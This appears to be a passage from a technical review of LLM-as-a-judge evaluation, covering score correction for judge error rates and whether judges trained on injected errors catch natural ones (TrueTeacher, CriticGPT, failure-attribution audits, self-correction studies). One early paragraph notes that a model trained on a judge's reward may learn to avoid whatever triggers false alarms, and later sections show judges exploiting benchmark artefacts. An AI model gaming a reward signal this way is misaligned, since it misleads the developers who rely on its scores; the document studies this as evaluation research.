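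Asking repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate test with 50 explanations of each kind, Park and colleagues asked for a verdict on each explanation five times. Every call found the contradictions, but 58% of the omissions went undetected in all five calls.

### When more false alarms are worth accepting

Whether higher recall justifies more false alarms depends on what each mistake costs. If a missed error costs M and a false alarm costs A, the change is worthwhile when

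p × ΔR × M > (1 − p) × ΔF × A

In the example of 1,000 answers, the retrained judge is the better choice if missing an error is more than 1.8 times (54 / 30) as bad as a false alarm. That is almost certainly true when a person reviews each flagged medical answer, since a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed error could harm a patient. The reviewer would have to read 152 answers instead of 68, still far fewer than all 1,000.

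False alarms do more harm when no one reviews the flags. A judge that automatically blocks answers would withhold 72 correct ones to stop 80 wrong ones. If the judge's verdicts serve as a reward signal, false alarms penalise the model being trained for correct answers, and it may learn to avoid whatever triggers them.

When errors are very rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. *HalluPeer* (2026) reports that a detector of false statements in scientific peer reviews caught all 20 errors in a set of 1,161 reviews, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, that is about 252 false alarms, and only 7% of the flags were right. The detector's accuracy would be 78%, compared with 98% for accepting every review. It could still narrow down what an editor has to read, but a flag alone is not enough reason to reject a review.

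### Correcting a reported score

A judge with known error rates can still give a fair estimate of how often a system is right, but only if the raw share of accepted answers is corrected for those errors. In the running example, 90% of the answers are correct, but the original judge accepts 93.2% of them and the retrained judge accepts 84.8%. If someone switched to the retrained judge between two releases of equal accuracy, the system would seem to have become 8.4 points worse.

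Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction first developed for medical tests. Let θ be the true share of correct answers and S the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts correct answers at a rate of 1 − F and wrong ones at a rate of 1 − R, so

S = θ(1 − F) + (1 − θ)(1 − R)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (S + R − 1) / (R − F)

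The formula gives θ = (0.848 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 − 0.08) = 0.90 for the retrained judge and θ = (0.932 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.50 − 0.02) = 0.90 for the original judge. R must be greater than F, and when they are close, a small error in S causes a large error in θ.

Developers have to estimate R and F from a calibration set, a group of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. With n answers graded by the judge alone, m_w wrong answers in the calibration set and m_c correct ones, the approximate variance of the corrected score is

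[S(1 − S)/n + (1 − θ)² R(1 − R)/m_w + θ² F(1 − F)/m_c] / (R − F)²

For the retrained judge, 1,000 test answers and a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers give a 95% margin of about ±7.4 points. Lee and colleagues show that an equal split is often inefficient. When most answers are correct, the false-alarm rate affects the result more, so the calibration set should include more correct answers to measure that rate. Using their rule, the split would be about 156 correct and 44 wrong answers, which reduces the margin to about ±6.4 points. Their full method also adjusts the estimates for small samples.

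In a test on six chatbots with human preference votes, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar systems.

Sometimes a developer would do better without a judge. If people labelled 200 random answers from the system in the running example, the margin would be about ±4.2 points, which is smaller than the margin from the retrained judge with 200 calibration labels. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues compared on the chatbot votes would have given a smaller margin than human labels alone. Even with unlimited test answers, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers needs at least 85% accuracy on both to have any advantage over human labels alone, and about 93% if the system is right 90%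 of the time. A judge is more worthwhile when the developer can reuse one calibration set for many systems or releases.

Reuse is possible because the correction allows the share of wrong answers to change. Several other corrections, including the popular prediction-powered inference, become biased when it does. But R and F must stay the same, and they may not if the calibration set contains injected errors. Suppose the retrained judge catches 90% of injected errors but only 80% of natural ones, and half of a new system's answers are wrong. The judge accepts 56% of the answers. Correcting with a recall of 90% leaves the score at 56%, 6 points above the system's true accuracy.

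## Whether judges trained on injected errors catch natural ones

A judge trained on injected errors usually catches fewer natural errors than its score on held-out injected ones suggests. The gap varies widely between studies. In some, almost none of the judge's ability to detect injected errors carried over to natural ones, while in one, a detector trained only on injected errors caught every natural error in the test.

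### How injected errors differ from natural ones

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts collections of errors by origin. It places semi-natural errors between natural and injected ones. A model makes these errors by itself, but under conditions a developer has arranged, such as a missing source passage.

An injected error usually affects only a few words and is the only error in its answer, whereas natural errors often occur together. For example, a model that confuses two museums with similar names could get the hours, price and closing day wrong.

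The location of an injected error also has little to do with what models find hard. An editor picks a fact that is easy to change, but a model tends to go wrong where the source is confusing. If the museum's page lists summer and winter hours, the likely mistake is to give the wrong season's closing time. A judge that only checks whether the time appears on the page would probably catch an invented 19:00, but it would accept the wrong season's time.

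Some natural errors don't resemble edits. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala-to-English translation, cites an argument by Guerreiro and colleagues that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from the ones translation systems make. Their categories of natural error include translations that keep repeating themselves and translations that have little or nothing to do with the source, and changing one fact would produce neither.

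Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared injected and natural errors by hand. In XSum's very short summaries, 60% of a model's errors brought in information that the article didn't contain. Only 14% of the longer CNN/DailyMail summaries had errors, and most of those errors misreported events that the article did describe, often because the model had shortened or merged sentences. The errors produced by FactCC's word-swapping rules matched neither pattern well, and those about events came almost entirely from pronoun swaps.

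### Edited summaries and real ones

Goyal and Durrett then trained classifiers on injected errors and tested them on summaries written by real models. They made one training set with FactCC's rules. For another, they had a model paraphrase a correct summary, took its tenth-best attempt and treated any new information in it as an error. Each set had 40,000 to 50,000 examples per news collection. They also trained on 2,000 XSum summaries with human labels. The table gives balanced accuracy across three designs of classifier:

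| Training data | Real errors, CNN/DailyMail | Real errors, XSum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FactCC's rules | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries | 56% at best | 66–79% |

The same classifiers scored over 90% on held-out injected errors for CNN/DailyMail, but were barely better than guessing on real XSum errors. Training on a much smaller set of natural errors worked far better, though classifiers trained on natural XSum errors also did badly on CNN/DailyMail. Natural errors vary so much between systems that a judge needs training errors like those of the systems it will grade.

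The best XSum result, 79%, came from a classifier trained to identify which words were wrong. A classifier trained only on whether each summary was correct scored 66%. Word-level labels are expensive to collect for natural errors, but error injection produces them automatically.

Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, found a way to use natural errors without human labels. They had five models of different sizes summarise news articles, and a much larger model, FLAN-PaLM, labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. They compared the result with four sets of edited summaries, using 100,000 examples from each. All the examples came from CNN/DailyMail articles. They added each set to ANLI, which MiniCheck also used, and trained the same 11-billion-parameter model:

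| Training data | AUROC, CNN/DailyMail articles | AUROC, XSum articles | AUROC, whole benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANLI only | 0.811 | 0.850 | 0.820 |
| Plus FactEdit (edited) | 0.830 | 0.740 | 0.784 |
| Plus DocNLI (edited) | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.800 |
| Plus FactCC (edited) | 0.842 | 0.813 | 0.824 |
| Plus FalseSum (edited) | 0.878 | 0.754 | 0.808 |
| Plus TrueTeacher (natural) | 0.879 | 0.860 | 0.864 |

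Training on each of the four sets of edited summaries made the model worse on XSum articles, and three of the sets made it worse overall. The comparison somewhat favours TrueTeacher because its summarisation models were trained on XSum, so the summaries they generated as training data resembled those in the XSum tests, even though the articles were different.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested how much of TrueTeacher's advantage came from better labels. When they kept FalseSum's edited summaries but had FLAN-PaLM relabel them, the overall AUROC rose from 0.808 to 0.853, within about 0.01 of the 0.864 reached by natural summaries with the better labels. For a smaller model, the difference was 0.03. When they corrupted TrueTeacher's labels to be about as inaccurate as FalseSum's, the AUROC was 0.855. Much of the poor performance of edited summaries seems to come from wrong labels, which a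 developer can fix.

These experiments used older models and made their edits with rules and gap-filling models. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the comparison with current LLM judges and prompted edits. The closest recent evidence is less discouraging, since training on synthetic examples improved MiniCheck's results on mostly natural errors, even after threshold tuning.

### Shortcuts and the answer-only test

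Matched harmless edits remove some of the clues that an answer was edited, such as its length, odd wording or a sentence that doesn't fit the rest, but a developer can't anticipate every clue.

A simple test is to hide the reference:

1. Take equal numbers of correct and edited answers, and split them into training and test sets by question.
2. Train a small classifier on the answers alone, without the reference or source.
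3. Measure its accuracy on the test questions, where guessing gets 50%.
4. Repeat the test for each type of edit, and on natural errors if there are enough.

If a museum closes at six and an injected error changes its hours to "from ten to seven", the answer alone doesn't show the mistake. A classifier that sees only the answer should therefore be close to 50% accurate on altered closing times. If it reaches 80%, the editing has left clues in the text. A high score isn't always a fault, because some errors are visible in the answer itself, such as two different closing times. But if the classifier finds 80% of injected errors and does no better than chance on natural ones, the judge is probably learning clues that won't exist in use.

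#### An audit of judges that locate errors

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) applied a similar test to judges that read the log of an AI agent's work and name the step that caused a failure. The benchmark Who&When Pro creates errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. In one log, the agent says a book is ready to be placed on the sofa, although it never found the book. A judge should have to read the earlier steps to notice this.

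Xu and Gao trained a classifier that scores each step using only the words in it. It found the faulty step in all 311 logs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, and in 95% of logs from a second agent. GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found 59% of the ALFAgent errors. The classifier gave high weights to ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now". The mistake may have been plain from the wording of some faulty steps, so this result alone doesn't prove that the injection left a trace.

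ALFAgent's logs were also obviously flawed because they stopped recording the agent's reasoning after the injected error. In 310 of the 311 logs, the faulty step was the last one with any reasoning.

Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two models on these labels, with two training runs each. To see whether the judges relied on where the reasoning stopped, they added text to the empty fields after the error and left the error itself unchanged. They tried a generic sentence saying that the log continues, then plausible reasoning about the task:

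| Judge | Original log | Generic sentence added | Task-related reasoning added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 100%, 99.7% | 70%, 41% | 2%, 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 99.7%, 99.7% | 86%, 98% | 64%, 69% |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 51% | 50% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 61% | 55% |

The generic sentence lowered the fine-tuned judges' scores by up to 59 points, and the task-related reasoning lowered them by up to 99. Adding the generic sentence before the error, rather than after it, did not lower the scores of the two fine-tuned models tested this way. The near-perfect scores on unseen tasks therefore depended heavily on an accidental pattern in how the benchmark injected errors. The same could happen with museum answers if the editing model tended to stop writing soon after the changed fact.

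#### Injected and natural failures side by side

Another benchmark in the audit, AFTraj, has 108 injected failures and 55 natural ones. Xu and Gao compared prompted judges with two simple classifiers that had trained on other AFTraj logs:

| Method | Injected failures located | Natural failures located |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier using the words of one step | 66% | 20% |
| Classifier using Qwen3-8B's internal states | 78% | 31% |
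| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 64% | 55% |

The trained classifiers did about 46 points worse on natural failures than on injected ones, but part of this gap comes from differences in the type of task. Every coding failure in the test was injected, while most failures in agentic tool-use tasks were natural. Among the 68 failures in these tool-use tasks, the gap was only 9 to 13 points, and the sample was so small that the true gap could be zero.

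A larger comparison within agentic tasks, with 468 failures, supports a milder conclusion. A classifier that read the words of each step located 64% of injected failures, while one that saw only features such as length and position located 45%. For natural failures, the first classifier located 58% and the second 63%, so reading the words helped only when the error was injected.

*OptArgus* (2026), which tests detectors of errors in mathematical optimisation models, avoids this subject-matter problem because its injected and natural errors start from the same 484 problems. For the natural set, several models attempt the problems and experts label the results. A developer with a list of museum questions could do the same by editing the correct answers for one test and collecting a model's own answers for the other.

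### Errors that a model makes itself

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (December 2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues tested whether injected errors can teach a model to notice its own mistakes. They used three small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2) and had them multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

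Two versions of each model were trained for each task. One was trained only on correct worked solutions. The other was trained on a mix in which 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% had one to four injected errors. For example, one solution gave 9,872 + 86,380 as 106,252 instead of 96,252. Each error was followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The training loss excluded the wrong step, so the model learned to recognise and correct errors without learning to make them.

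Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points. On Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama, and not at all for Gemma.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues gave the second version of each model a solution that stopped just after its first error, then checked whether the next line admitted the mistake. Some of these errors were injected, and others came from the version trained only on correct solutions:

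| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Model-made errors recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Qwen corrected 40% of the model-made multiplication errors, compared with 99% of the injected ones. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time.

Error types missing from the injected set can't explain the multiplication results. Wu and colleagues based their edits on real model mistakes, such as a forgotten carry. They took 100 natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 injected errors at the same point in each solution. The injected errors included the exact natural error in 95% to 99% of cases. They did not report the same check for Sudoku, where Qwen's recognition fell the most.

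The remaining difference is where the errors occur. The program put errors in random places, whereas a model makes mistakes where it rates a wrong step as likely. If one model rates 106,252 as a likely answer to a sum, a closely related model may too.

This study tests self-correction, not judging. The models had no reference answer and had to interrupt a solution to object to the previous line. A judge with a reference can see that 18:00 and 19:00 differ without working out when the museum closes. The result matters more for judges that have no reference, especially if they grade models from their own family and share their weaknesses. Wu and colleagues also didn't count needless corrections, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. The study is still good evidence that a training set can contain exactly the right errors and fail to teach a model to recognise them in their natural setting.

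### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is the best-known attempt to train on injected errors and test on natural ones. It was a version of GPT-4 that wrote criticisms of code instead of giving verdicts. McAleese and colleagues trained it as follows:

1. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and explained it as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the damaged code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. (OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly.)
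3. The contractor rated three model-written criticisms of the code alongside their own explanation.
4. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write criticisms that scored well.

OpenAI updated the critic in step 2 twice, so many of the later bugs had to evade an early version of CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues report that this made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also ran a version of the shortcut test by training classifiers to recognise tampered code. Small models struggled to do this, so the bugs had no obvious giveaway.

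CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code did. Reviewers preferred the models' criticisms to human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch these bugs at the same rate as CriticGPT.

The natural test used bugs that ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already noticed. Reviewers preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's equally often. CriticGPT was still useful, but its advantage over people was smaller than on inserted bugs. Without an extra search step that produced longer criticisms, it was sometimes less thorough than ChatGPT. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

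That comparison was slightly unfair to CriticGPT, because ChatGPT had much more training. CriticGPT caught more natural bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. A critic trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 graded this test. McAleese and colleagues suspect that reviewers rated criticisms less consistently without a known bug to check them against. As in *TrueTeacher*, reliable labels seem to have mattered a great deal.

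The natural bugs were also fairly easy to find, since a person had already found each one. In a harder test, contractors had to choose between a working and a failing model-written solution to a competition problem, and criticisms from an early critic didn't significantly help them. Today's models are far stronger, but the test illustrates how a set of natural errors that people have already caught can make a critic look better than it is.

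### Errors taken from newspaper corrections

Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) based the injected errors in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* on real ones. They sorted 234 published corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei into 11 categories. Wrong names were the most common (57), followed by errors involving a whole phrase (30) and wrong numbers (29). Another 23 were kanji errors, in which the writer chose characters with the right pronunciation but the wrong meaning.

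Replacement rules for seven of the categories produced about 47,000 edited articles for training. Models had to mark the wrong words in an article without a reference. On edited test articles, fine-tuning raised the word-level F1 of Qwen3-Swallow-8B from 11% to 36%. GPT-5.4 reached 52% with only six examples in its prompt.

GPT-5.4 then scored only 17% on 147 real errors from the corrections. A likely reason for the drop is that these errors had already got past the newspaper's editors. Many probably also required background knowledge that the article didn't provide. The drop doesn't come from errors too large for the rules to imitate, because all 147 could be fixed by replacing words.

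Iwamoto and colleagues didn't test the fine-tuned models on the real errors, so the study can't show how much the training carried over. Discouragingly, the fine-tuned Qwen model beat GPT-5.4 on edits that were noticeable from clumsy grammar or the replaced word alone, so it had evidently learned, in part, to spot bad edits.

The study also shows why the errors used to train a judge of model answers shouldn't copy human mistakes, a concern that BUMP's hand-written errors raised too. Iwamoto and colleagues checked 620 wrong model answers from two collections for kanji errors, wrong units and numbers with too many or too few digits, and found only one case.

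### Detectors that did catch natural errors

The most encouraging result comes from *HalluPeer*. Its detector, trained only on injected errors, caught all 20 errors in a set of authentic peer reviews. With so few errors, a perfect score is compatible with a true recall of about 83%. The detector also raised many false alarms.

*HalluPeer*'s way of writing errors may have helped. Several language models and human experts drew up a detailed tree of errors specific to peer review, such as the false claim that a paper lacks a comparison. A filter then matched each type of error to sentences where it would seem natural, so wrong numbers went into sentences about experiments but not into comments on the writing. The results also held up when a different model wrote the errors, so the detector probably hadn't just learned one model's style.

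In a more typical case, *HalluGen* (2025) trained a detector on synthetic errors in restored images, such as scans that a model had sharpened. On held-out synthetic errors, its AUROC was 0.91 for details that conflicted with the original measurement and 0.77 for invented details that were compatible with it. On real outputs, its AUROC fell to 0.73, still well above chance.

### Making the training errors more useful

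#### Errors that a judge misses

Selecting errors that an existing judge misses, as OpenAI's contractors did, keeps the training set from filling up with easy examples, but it doesn't make the errors natural. The bugs inserted for CriticGPT were harder for people to find than natural ones, and more severe on average.

Keeping only the edits that a judge accepts also raises the share of bad labels. Suppose 200 of 10,000 edits are harmless and the other 9,800 are real errors. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 5% and an error recall of 80% accepts 190 of the harmless edits and misses 1,960 of the real errors. The share of bad labels therefore rises from 2% to almost 9%, so the label check has to be stricter than usual.

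*SPC* (2025) automatically checks whether an injected error actually breaks the solution. It trains one model to insert wrong steps into solutions and another, the critic, to catch them. For each altered step, a third model finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The pair is kept only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeed and all the attempts from the altered step fail. This removes harmless edits that the critic was right to accept. The check works only for questions with a checkable final answer, and it discards real errors from which the third model can recover.

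#### Errors from the models being judged

*TrueTeacher* provides the best evidence in favour of collecting natural errors. A developer can collect them by labelling answers from the models that the judge will grade. Weaker models supply errors faster. In *TrueTeacher*, the smallest summarisation model produced inconsistent summaries 68% of the time and the largest 14%, according to FLAN-PaLM's labels. But a weak model's errors may not resemble those of the models the judge will grade.

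Labelling the examples correctly is the difficult part. When experts checked 100 of *TrueTeacher*'s examples, they found that 49 of the 50 "inconsistent" labels were correct, but only 40 of the 50 "consistent" labels were. A judge trained on these labels learns to accept some errors. Error injection tends to cause the opposite problem, because a harmless edit leaves a correct answer labelled "incorrect". Using both sources would at least keep the wrong labels from all erring in the same direction.

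#### Error types at their natural frequencies

It makes sense to inject the types of error that models really make, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. CriticGPT neglects rare error types, which suggests that the mix of types matters. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) gives another example, though it trains a model to complete code rather than judge it. After training on four types of synthetic error, the model produced exactly the right completion more than 60% of the time on a benchmark with the same four types. On real edits by developers, it did so about 4% of the time, up from 0.2% before training. Exact matching is a harsh test for real edits, but the paper also lists common mistakes that its four types leave out, such as counting one item too many or too few.

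Wu and colleagues provide the main evidence that tuning error frequencies isn't enough. They chose their error types from observed mistakes and tuned the frequencies on a separate model, yet recognition of natural errors still fell sharply in most of their tests.

#### A small share of natural errors

A developer with only a few natural errors can train a judge on injected errors first and then on the natural ones. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) trains a bug detector this way, using injected bugs to teach it the task before moving to real ones. It reports that the detector works well on real bugs of three types. Goyal and Durrett's results also support collecting even a modest number of natural errors, since training on 2,000 human-labelled summaries gave better results on XSum than training on 40,000 synthetic ones.

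Mixing natural errors into the training data may not be enough. The AFTraj classifiers were trained on 421 injected and 217 natural failures, and they still did much better on injected ones. However, they were very simple models, and the difference in subject matter explains some of the gap.

Natural errors used for training can't also be used for testing. If a developer has 300 natural errors and keeps 100 for the test, a measured recall of 75% has a 95% margin of about ±8.5 points. Keeping 200 reduces the margin to ±6 points. When natural errors are this scarce, they should go to testing first, because held-out injected errors can't measure how well the judge catches natural ones.
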